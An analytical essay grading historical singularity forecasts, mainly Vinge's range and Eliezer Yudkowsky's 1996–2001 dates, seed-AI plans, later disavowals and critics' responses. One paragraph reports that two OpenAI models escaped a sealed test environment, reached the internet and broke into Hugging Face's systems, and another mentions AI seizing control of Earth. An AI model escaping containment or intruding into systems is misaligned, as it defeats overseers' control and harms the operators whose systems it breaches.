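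Vinge would also have counted a person so closely connected to a computer that the pair was superhuman. The Riemann proof looks a little like this. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he started with an easier version of the setting and steered the work towards one where he could hope to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. But in 1993 Vinge thought a PhD with a good workstation could ace any written intelligence test, and he still put the singularity at least twelve years away. So he must have wanted more from such a team than outstanding results on hard problems.

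The main counterargument concerns breadth. The strict definition that Vinge was already using in 2007 requires the new minds to surpass people in every intellectual and creative way. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that the philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant" for a system that is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others, and "superintelligence" for one that exceeds people in virtually every area. If excellence in a few fields were enough, a chess computer would arguably have fulfilled the forecast already.

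People also still choose the problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that a threshold has clearly been crossed but that this is not yet a post-human singularity, since human researchers set the agenda, supply the first strategies and must interpret the results. Smith makes a similar concession. He bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and a fully automated supply chain, which implies that it lacks at least one of them.

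An AI's escape from containment doesn't by itself show that it is superhuman, because a machine can escape from a flawed enclosure without being smarter than people. Vinge argued that nobody could keep even a weakly superhuman machine confined. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter (2026) recount the incident in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* but still reject Altman's claim.

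On balance, the event Vinge predicted has not happened yet. One can argue that it has by accepting the weak kind of superhumanity and overlooking the gaps in what AI can do. Even the Riemann proof may not be enough for the strong kind, because people might have found a proof by thinking for longer. Williams notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it, and if it is correct, a human has also proved the hypothesis.

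### What the range implies now

The upper bound of 2030 is still open, so a grader can't yet mark the range right or wrong. But the passing years should affect how confident anyone is in it. As an illustration, take the same reading of "surprised" as before, with 5 percent on each side of the range and 90 percent spread evenly over its 26 years. Each of those years then gets about 3.46 percent. If the event has not happened and *n* years of the range remain, the chance that it will happen by the end of 2030 is:

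3.46*n* ÷ (3.46*n* + 5)

| No superhuman intelligence by the end of | Years left in the range | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 26 | 95% |
| 2018 | 12 | 89% |
| 2026 | 4 | 73% |
| 2028 | 2 | 58% |
| 2029 | 1 | 41% |

The chance falls slowly at first because most of the remaining probability still lies inside the range. It drops only about five points in the fourteen years to the end of 2018, then sixteen points in the next eight years. So Vinge had little reason to revise his range in 2018, but a forecaster who repeats it at the end of 2026, and still gives superhuman intelligence a 95 percent chance of arriving by 2030, needs new evidence. To raise the chance from 73 percent back to 95, that evidence would have to be about seven times as likely to appear if superhuman intelligence is coming by 2030 as if it isn't.

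The events of 2026 might be that strong. Clark gave a 60 percent or higher chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. These dates all fall within Vinge's range, though Clark's and Todd's are for automated research, which could arrive some time before a superhuman mind.

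Others expect no such runaway. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). *State of play of AI progress* argued in 2025 that AI research is too messy to automate quickly and that progress depends too heavily on growing compute to become self-sustaining. METR's finding that faster compute growth did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic weakens the second point. But the sceptics and Cotra agree that improvements become harder to find. If that difficulty grows faster than AI's help, progress could fall back towards its old pace before 2030. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that is only the first of the four years left in Vinge's range.

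## Yudkowsky's dates from 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky gave several dates for the singularity in less than five years, whereas Vinge kept the same range for twenty-five. Most of Yudkowsky's revisions moved the date earlier. He also planned to build the machine that would cause the singularity, so some of his dates are predictions and others are deadlines he set for himself.

Yudkowsky's singularity dates begin with "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he published when he was seventeen. He announced it on 18 November 1996 in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) as "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". The essay was mainly about how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be. He also offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

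### The sum in "Staring into the Singularity"

The essay opens with a short argument, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes on her blog. Computing speed doubles every two years, and each doubling takes two years of work by engineers. Now suppose that the engineers are AIs running on the computers they design. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AIs do two years of work in one year, so the next doubling takes only a year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

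2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. After ten doublings, the computers are about a thousand times faster and less than a day and a half of the four years is left. The infinitely many remaining doublings all happen in that time. Yudkowsky called the end of the series the singularity.

The series adds up to a runaway of four years, starting when AIs match human researchers, whether that happens in 2021 or 2300. To get a calendar date, Yudkowsky took the starting point from the same kind of hardware calculation that Moravec and Bostrom used.

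He worked it out ten days after announcing the essay. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to someone who had praised that technology in an interview with *Fortune* magazine. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12, with a doubling every eighteen months. Computers therefore had to become 100,000 times faster:

1.5 years × log₂(100,000) = 1.5 × 16.6 ≈ 25 years

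That puts parity in late 2021. If the first doubling after parity takes eighteen months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 3 years in total, and Yudkowsky gave the date of the singularity as "approximately 2025". He told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years.

In the same letter he called these arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish also grow by doubling but don't outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. So he offered 2025 as a rough sketch, though he stated the conclusion to a stranger as a fact.

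People usually connect the essay with 2021. In the passage that Papworth quotes, Yudkowsky told readers to plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021". This sounds more like a date for hardware parity, which his 1996 letter also puts in late 2021, although AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* treats it as his date for the singularity. If 2021 is the parity date, then 2021 and 2025 belong to one forecast, in which the runaway starts in 2021 and ends in 2025.

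The 2021 date may not have been in the essay from the beginning. AI Impacts cites version 1.2.5 and dates it to 1996, but *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is from May 2001. By then Yudkowsky expected the singularity much earlier than 2021, so the date was probably left over from an earlier version.

### Why faster computers are not enough

Yudkowsky later rejected the method. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he called Moore's law a "red herring" that can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. He was responding to the claim that Moore's law is already self-reinforcing because chip engineers use computers to design better computers.

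To test the claim, he imagined that engineers at Intel could only use computers from 1998, and then that they were given computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they couldn't learn anything from the design. He guessed that "not all that much happens" in either case, because the speed of their computers isn't what limits the engineers. The doubling time might go from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers and to seventeen with the newer ones.

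He compared this to someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 of interest every year. The bond raises the buyer's income once. The income would grow exponentially only if the buyer kept reinvesting the interest.

One commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design or simulate on old computers. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and pay somewhat more, but he admitted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. His figures of seventeen and nineteen months are guesses, since he had no data from Intel. Still, the objection would have to be very strong for the halving series to hold, because that series requires each doubling of computer speed to cut the next doubling time in half.

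The series works only if the researchers themselves run on the chips. Yudkowsky restated this case as an equation. Let *y* be the amount of time the researchers have experienced and *t* the time on the calendar. Computer speed grows exponentially with *y*, and *y* grows at a rate set by computer speed:

dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

*C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. As the date approaches *C*, the time the researchers have experienced goes to infinity, as in the 1996 sum.

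Yudkowsky said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". Known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time, and the scenario only makes minds faster, whereas he cared more about making them smarter. If chip progress hit an obstacle that took ten years of work to overcome, researchers running 64 times faster would get past it in about two months. But the loop can stop completely if more work no longer produces faster chips. In the comments, Robin Hanson called the model extremely stark and said it left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models.

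The equation also assumes that everything else in chip research speeds up along with thought, so Yudkowsky gave his imaginary researchers faster sensors and robot hands. If a doubling takes two years at first, and three months of each one go to building and testing that can't be sped up, ten doublings take six years instead of four. Every later doubling still takes at least three months. Computers would keep improving very quickly, but their speed would never become infinite.

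### How 2008 first appeared

In October 1997 Yudkowsky wrote to the mailing list that the singularity could occur "any time now". Another member, Dan Clemmensen, placed him in the "any day now" camp. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, replied that he meant this more as a potential than a probability. He thought the most probable year was 2008.

Yudkowsky got 2008 from what he called his "oddest calculating method yet". Between 1980 and 1995, he wrote, the expected date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier per year. Each year would therefore bring it two years closer, one because time had passed and one because the estimate had moved. In 1995 it was 25 years away, so the distance would reach zero after twelve and a half years, around 2008. He found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta".

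The programmer Hal Finney replied that the singularity seemed to stay 20 to 30 years in the future, and asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted it for 2035. Yudkowsky answered from memory, in a message that Finney (1997) quotes in the same thread. He thought the figure came from Moravec's first calculation, which he dated to about 1980 or possibly 1984.

The answer depends heavily on when Moravec made the calculation. If he made it in 1984, the same method gives 2005. In his 1978 essay, Moravec had expected truly smart machines by 2010. A line from that estimate to the 1995 estimate of 2020 slopes the other way and puts the singularity around 2056. If Finney was right and the distance never shrinks, the method gives no date at all. Two points are too few for a trend, particularly when one is a number Yudkowsky half remembered from a book he had lent out.

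### "The Plan to Singularity" and the race with nanotechnology

Two years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it". He set a target date of 2010, though he would have preferred 2005, for finishing a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and becomes superhuman by redesigning itself.

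Yudkowsky wrote that this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for getting there before more destructive technologies did. His main concern was nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build things atom by atom, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He thought it equally possible that both AI and nanotechnology would develop more slowly. He wrote that the world couldn't count on having a finished AI by 2005, or on having until 2020 to finish one.

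Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology comes from another essay, which he last revised in 1999, at about twenty. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the relevant passages. Yudkowsky had seen a graph in which the smallest objects people could manipulate reached the size of atoms around 2035. He thought the graph was already out of date, because researchers had spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms and laboratories could make any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein. He believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, was giving a ballpark figure of 2013. Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010". He considered deliberate misuse a virtual certainty, and thought the technology would be powerful enough to destroy the planet.

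These were real achievements, but putting a few atoms in place with a probe is a long way from a machine that builds useful objects in bulk. Yudkowsky thought the gap was mostly a matter of information. He wrote that with a time machine, 100K of data from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. That may be true, but there are about 2^800,000 possible files of that size, and he had no estimate of how long it would take to find the right one.

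Yudkowsky's plan for winning the race relied on many volunteers. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he wanted programmers around the world to develop the AI's core as open-source software, as they had done with Linux. He called this core "Aicore" and wanted a new programming language, Flare, to go with it. The first products would be modest tools that help people find errors in software. Businesses would buy them to save money, an industry would grow around them, and its improvements would go back into the AI. At the end, the project would rent a supercomputer to run what he called the "Last Program".

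Yudkowsky chose programming because he thought it was the natural domain of AI. People have a visual cortex for seeing but no "codic cortex" for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. Coding is now one of the fields in which AI is strongest, which supports his guess, though nobody achieved this with his approach.

Yudkowsky also proposed a non-profit institute that would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people with a major sponsor. He warned that an institute of this size might not be enough to reach the singularity by 2005 or 2010.

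### How the seed AI was supposed to work

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) explained self-improvement in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the hardware the program runs on, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. A more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again.

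Whether the program takes off depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If each gain is half as large as the last, the gains add up to only twice the first, and the program stalls. If each is 90 percent as large, they add up to ten times the first. If each is at least as large as the last, the total keeps growing until something else, such as hardware, runs out. Yudkowsky called the start of this self-sustaining phase the "Transcend Point".

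Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck before reaching human level. He considered Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. It had produced promising results in games and circuit design, but it couldn't program itself to work in new fields. Yudkowsky thought the main obstacle was that such a program doesn't understand its own architecture. He predicted that once an AI did, a "sharp snap upwards" would carry it rapidly past human level.

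The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead straight to a far superior one. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. The argument for it was that nearly all humans have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps every mind gets stuck at that level. Yudkowsky replied that humans don't redesign their own brains, so their level is weak evidence about a mind that can. An AI with human abilities would also have the speed and precision of a computer, like the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the computer Deep Blue inside his head. But Yudkowsky wrote several times that More could be right.

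Yudkowsky was just as unsure about hardware. He thought a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of the human brain, or might reach human ability with a tenth of the brain's power. These guesses differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about ten doublings, or fifteen years at eighteen months per doubling. Any date based on this theory should therefore have had a range of at least fifteen years, before allowing for doubts about the software.

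### The January 2001 post

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a reader, wrote that he remembered Yudkowsky predicting the singularity for 2035, then 2025, and now 2008, before he would have paid off his mortgage. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) told him not to count on escaping the mortgage, because "the range still goes up to 2020". He added that 2025 now seemed so ridiculously far beyond the expected date that Fehlinger could "rely on it".

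The sequence Fehlinger remembered is slightly oversimplified. In 1997 Yudkowsky had already named 2008, and the 2035 date may have been the figure he credited to Moravec. Still, Yudkowsky accepted that his estimate had moved, and gave four reasons.

Yudkowsky believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself. He had once imagined the whole human race pooling its computers and programming skill to do it, but now he thought he could do it on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

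He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude". With one doubling every eighteen months, the time saved is:

1.5 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 15 years, or 1.5 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 20 years

If we apply this to the 1996 letter, the singularity moves from 2025 to 2010 or 2005, the two target dates in "The Plan to Singularity". Yudkowsky didn't say he derived them this way, and he set them mainly by the threat of nanotechnology, but the cut is large enough to explain the whole drop in his estimate without his other reasons.

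He justified the cut by arguing that neurons are slow. They work at about 200 hertz, so the brain needs an enormous number of them for work that a fast processor could do one step at a time. A spreadsheet would also need a huge amount of parallel hardware if that hardware ran at 200 hertz. This is a fair reason to think that a computer might need fewer operations than the brain. But it doesn't establish how many fewer, and a cut of three or four orders of magnitude is at least as large as the whole range of his 1998 guesses.

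Yudkowsky added that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and that cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the singularity idea had too, to a lesser extent.

Finally, Yudkowsky had gone from asking how ludicrous it was to imagine that he would ever collect Social Security, the American state pension, to asking how soon he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity. The first question calls for a date by which the singularity will almost certainly have happened, and the second for a date before which it probably won't have. Switching questions this way gives a much earlier year even if the forecaster has learned nothing about AI. This may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because his latest plausible date had also moved, to 2020.

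Yudkowsky's dates were not unusual among "Singularitarians", people who worked to bring the singularity about. Worley's undated introduction to the movement, *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, put the nearest predictions of a runaway between 2005 and 2010 and the more conservative ones as late as 2030. Worley wrote that if no runaway had happened by then, most Singularitarians would conclude that a disaster had probably prevented it.

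### The Singularity Institute's estimate

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000, with Yudkowsky as a research fellow. He soon added a note to "The Plan to Singularity" in which he called much of it obsolete. A private team would now build the seed AI in three stages, without the open-source volunteers and perhaps without the new industry that the old plan had called for. He thought that a better understanding of seed AI might let the institute succeed with fewer resources, and he kept the old plan in case the problem turned out to be harder.

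In 2001, according to Garfinkel, the institute expected its "final stage AI" to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". By "transhumanity" it meant superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky later explained that he had arrived at such a range by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. The writer Kevin Kelly nevertheless listed him under 2005, the earliest year of the range.

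In the 2001 text of "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky wrote that he had a target date for the singularity and did not "project" when it would occur. He wanted it to happen in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving that if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The Singularity Institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

By 2001, Yudkowsky thought the singularity was likely to come in 2008, the same year his institute wanted to finish its AI program. The match was hardly a coincidence, since he mostly expected to bring about the singularity himself. Accepting his estimate therefore meant accepting a small team's schedule for a program it had barely begun to write.

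### What became of Flare and the design

The programming language, Flare, was an early test of that schedule. Adrian Tymes, a member of the mailing list, had offered to help build part of the plan, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for his notes. On 19 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal (fwd)* explained that work on Flare couldn't begin without at least one full-time person to run it. Five days later he wrote that he didn't have a complete Flare document yet.

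In the *Wired* article *Making HAL Your Pal*, McCullagh (2001) reported that Yudkowsky, then 21, had spent the last eight months writing an essay about what happens when computers become far smarter than people. Its subject was "Friendly AI", his name for AI that is safe for humans. The essay may well have been a better use of his time, but it left him less for a program that he hoped to finish within a few years.

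According to the foreword to Flare's documentation, also from 2001, "Flare is really good" and the project expected to solve problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language. Flare never caught on, and nobody built a seed AI with it.

"Coding a Transhuman AI" described the design of the AI itself. Yudkowsky presented it as the first serious attempt to design a machine that could become smarter than people, then replaced it with the paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". By 2005 he was working on a successor to that theory, which he thought a few brilliant programmers could turn into a seed AI. Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on "Coding a Transhuman AI", though he admits he only skimmed it. Today's trained neural networks certainly did not come from Yudkowsky's design, since he wanted to write the essential parts of a mind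 by hand.

### Grading the dates

| What Yudkowsky or the institute wrote | Form of the date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996: singularity in "approximately 2025" | Projection | Wrong, perhaps by only a few years |
| 1997: 2008 is the most probable year | Projection | Wrong |
| 1999: nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | Projection | Wrong |
| 1999–2000: a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005 | Target date | Missed |
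| January 2001: range up to 2020, and 2025 is safe to rely on | Projection | Wrong |
| 2001: superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Projection | Wrong |
| 2001: a reasonable chance of 2005 with $100 million a year | Conditional forecast | Untested |
| 2001: "the numbers match" in 2021 | Projection, probably of hardware | Right as a hardware date, and a little late |

The projections of superhuman intelligence all failed, and that judgment doesn't depend on a disputed definition. The institute's range ended with 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released GPT-4, which was still far from superhuman.

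Yudkowsky called the method behind his 1997 estimate odd and the arguments in his 1996 letter implausible, so those misses are weak evidence about his judgement. His 2001 statements reflect worse on it, because he had chosen a range of dates that he thought the singularity was unlikely to fall outside, and he told a reader to rely on its coming by 2025.

Yudkowsky's earliest date was his most accurate. The hardware arrived ahead of his schedule, when the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 operations per second in 2018. If superhuman intelligence comes in the next few years, the rough estimate he made as a teenager will have missed by less than most of those he made after years of thinking about how to build it. What he learned in between made his forecast worse because he relied so heavily on his own design and on the cut in computing power.

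Yudkowsky's reduced hardware estimate is hard to refute directly. Supercomputers passed it by 2005, so he could say that only the right program was missing. But then the estimate didn't help to date the singularity. Garfinkel also points out that huge amounts of computing power have been central to recent progress in AI, which suggests that Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a small cluster to be enough. On his later website, Yudkowsky wrote that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

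The institute missed the target dates, as it had no seed AI in 2005 or 2010. But Yudkowsky had said that 2010 was not the most likely date and that the institute might be too small to meet it, so it would be unfair to count 2010 as a failed prediction based on the plan alone. The 2005 date in the essay depended on funding of $100 million a year, which nobody gave him, so that forecast is untested. However, little in the later history of his design suggests that money was all it lacked.

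Yudkowsky's nanotechnology date was a prediction about what other people would build, so a lack of funds doesn't excuse the error. Nobody had machines that could build arbitrary things atom by atom at the end of 2010, and nobody has them now. The error also affected his other dates. He set the seed AI deadline so that the institute would finish before nanotechnology could be used as a weapon, and in January 2001 he cited rapid progress in nanotechnology as one reason to expect the singularity sooner. The institute missed its deadline, but the weapon had not been built by then either.

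## How Yudkowsky disowned his early dates and what critics make of them

Yudkowsky has disowned everything he published in the years when he was putting dates on the singularity. On his homepage, he tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", and adds, "I do not share his opinions." In another version of the notice, he called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and described 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call".

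The notice covers all the dates he gave between 1996 and 2001, but it doesn't mention any of them or give a reason, so it's unclear whether he blames bad reasoning or bad luck, or whether he had the dates in mind at all. He said more about what went wrong in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008.

### The errors he named in 2008

In these essays Yudkowsky refers to his younger self by name and year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he calls his "mysterious view of morality" an especially embarrassing error, which led Eliezer1997 to think a superintelligence would be moral.

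Yudkowsky used to argue that there was no moral reason to slow down AI development. He reasoned that if some things really are right, a superintelligence will be clever enough to discover them and will act accordingly, and if nothing is right or wrong, an AI that kills everyone destroys nothing of value. The first case is mistaken because a machine can know what is right without doing it. If we took a superintelligence that maximises value and added a gnome at the start of its decision-making who changed "maximise" to "minimise", the machine would be just as intelligent but would do the opposite.

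Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that he grew up seeing people who worried about technology as opponents of progress. At nine he had read a book by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He first noticed the danger of nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether nanotechnological weapons would be easy to defend against. Some people proposed unbreakable walls of diamond, and he pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear bomb. By the end of the debate he had realised that humanity could die out.

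He thinks this should have made him reconsider all his plans, but it didn't. He decided to build AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, which he had been planning anyway, "but now, with a different reason". He had presented his target date of 2010 as a deadline that nanotechnology imposed on him, but he was in a hurry before he had the deadline. He doesn't retract the nanotechnology date itself or explain how he got it wrong.

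Yudkowsky comes closest to discussing his schedule in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In late 2002 he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and saw that, to the extent they made sense, they would have been disastrous. He concluded that he had failed to update his beliefs for six years and that he had to start saying "I don't know how to do this yet." He had avoided those words partly because saying them would lower his status. Other AGI researchers respected people who were ready to write code, and some had promised investors returns in five years. They had no concept of someone who intended to build an AGI but was still working out how.

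Yudkowsky doesn't say so, but that admission undermines the Singularity Institute's estimate of 2008 or 2010, which assumed that his team more or less knew how to build a superhuman AI. He presents the mistake as one about safety, and the 2008 essays are mainly about his belief that a superintelligence would be good by default. That belief probably shortened his schedule, since a team that expects to need no extra work on safety expects to finish sooner, but it had no bearing on how soon other people would develop nanotechnology.

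Yudkowsky published the essays on technophilia and on his own folly in September 2008. He had once considered 2008 the most probable year for the singularity, but neither essay mentions this. In a comment on the second essay, a reader called Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking.

### Garfinkel's criticism

The same question caused a long dispute in 2022. In his essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky had treated it as virtually certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought many readers accepted this largely on Yudkowsky's authority. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's record didn't justify so much trust.

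His two clearest examples are the forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 and the institute's forecast of superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020. He also criticised later claims, which the disavowal doesn't cover. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, for instance, Yudkowsky imagined a small team that combines deep new insights with published research, goes "down into their basement" and creates an AI able to reprogram itself.

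Garfinkel considered the nanotechnology forecast relevant because it resembles what Yudkowsky believes now. Both times, Yudkowsky was unusually confident that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone by default, and he built his career around that view. Garfinkel added that he had never seen Yudkowsky publicly take these failed forecasts into account, and trusted his current judgement less for that reason.

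He called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression. He hadn't fully read some of the works he criticised, and he saw about a 50 percent chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

After the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He came away with the impression that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He used the examples that came to mind first. When he realised he couldn't show they were representative, he labelled them cherry-picked instead of doing a full survey. He regretted leaving this explanation out of the post.

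He also conceded that the post did little to support its main claim, that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. In hindsight, he would have dropped that claim or argued for it properly. But he still thought the record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".

### Which of the replies succeed

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was barely twenty at the time, and that quoting him was like digging up someone's dumb high school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people that age conclude a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it.

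Yudkowsky (2021) himself weakens this defence in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He writes that he would like to say he was just a reckless teenager in 1999, but he was already getting invitations to online discussions of the singularity, and printed books mentioned him. He says he was wrong "in the capacity of a minor public intellectual on the topic". His age at the time is a reason to expect that his judgement has improved since, but the forecasts still belong in his record.

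Yudkowsky's disavowal of his early dates partly answers the criticism. The misses remain on his record, but a forecaster who admits that he reasoned badly is less likely to repeat the mistake than one who blames bad luck. Garfinkel knew about the disavowal and thought Yudkowsky had explained only his neglect of safety, which is a fair description of the 2008 essays.

Yudkowsky goes further in the 2021 essay, where he quotes a "certain teenaged futurist", himself, who wrote in 1999 that the most realistic estimate for a seed AI becoming superhuman was 2020 and that a nanotechnological war would come before 2015. He adds that using biology to predict when AI will arrive "didn't work when a certain teenager tried it". So he has publicly acknowledged that his AI dates failed and that the method behind some of them was bad. He was reluctant to dwell on it because he dislikes people who fail at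 something and then argue that nobody else could do better.

However, the essay doesn't explain what went wrong with the nanotechnology forecast, so Garfinkel's complaint still holds for the example that most resembles Yudkowsky's current warnings.

The objection that Garfinkel chose only bad examples undermines any broad conclusion about Yudkowsky's judgement, since a list of misses can't show how often he was right. It matters less for the dates, because every projection of superhuman intelligence he made between 1996 and 2001 failed, including those Garfinkel didn't pick. But he made them within five years and from many of the same beliefs, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

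The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the use that Garfinkel made of the record. In a reply to Garfinkel's post, he wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that others have no misses mostly because they have made no big claims. He accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but proposed correcting for this and still giving his ideas a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the key claims behind his research, and everyone else gives them 10 percent. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45 percent and give it 30 percent of the weight:

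0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

The research would then look about twice as promising as it did to everyone else, despite the large correction.

Another commenter answered that some decisions are much more sensitive to the exact probability. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, work to stop a pandemic from killing everyone matters in only one case in ten thousand, compared with half of cases if the chance is 50 percent.

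Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, whose early attention to AI risk was far more original than his dates, but it doesn't make the dates much more useful. A range of years is useful only if the forecaster's confidence in it is about right, and Ngo agrees that readers should discount Yudkowsky's confidence.

Critics of "The Plan to Singularity" mistake its target date for a prediction. The quoted estimate shows that in 1999 Yudkowsky was aiming for 2010 or earlier but considered 2020 more realistic. He recalls his attitude as "let's aim for 2005", and once had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention.

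But Garfinkel's example was a prediction, because the institute gave the range as its best guess of when its AI would become superhuman. The institute called it "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, which makes the miss less serious. However, Yudkowsky had widened the range until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it, and the institute didn't say how much funding the estimate assumed, so nobody can test whether funding was the problem.

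### The argument against dating AI from biology

The 2021 essay is also Yudkowsky's fullest account of why forecasts like his own fail. It is a series of imagined conversations, beginning with Moravec in 1988. The imagined Moravec expects strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers should match his estimate of the brain's computing power. He is confident because even a thousandfold error in that estimate would move the date by only about ten years.

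Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on two quantities that Moravec can't put on a graph. One is how much people know about building minds. The other is how much computing power they would need at any given level of knowledge. AI becomes possible when:

computing power available ≥ computing power needed, given what people know

The left side rises as hardware improves, and the right side falls as people learn more. Moravec has a good graph of only the left side, so he can't tell when the two will meet. Yudkowsky compares this with his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if this were exactly true, we couldn't work out when the world would be in danger without knowing the minimum IQ today.

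Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the brain gives even a rough estimate of the computing power AI would need, because engineers and evolution use resources so differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparisons of computing power are no better, and only seem better because people know so little about how brains compute.

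This goes too far, because computing power limited which methods AI researchers could try in 1988, whereas electricity didn't hold them back. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour had grown by only a few. He concluded that forecasters should model both but pay most attention to computing power.

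Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, supported this with a comparison of chess programs. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing if it had modern software, and for far less than a thousandth if it had modern hardware and the old software. But Christiano noted that the result reverses if the goal is to play as well as a modern program, because the old software can't reach that level however much computing power it gets. This second result supports Yudkowsky's view, since nobody in 1988 had software that could become a mind on a big enough machine.

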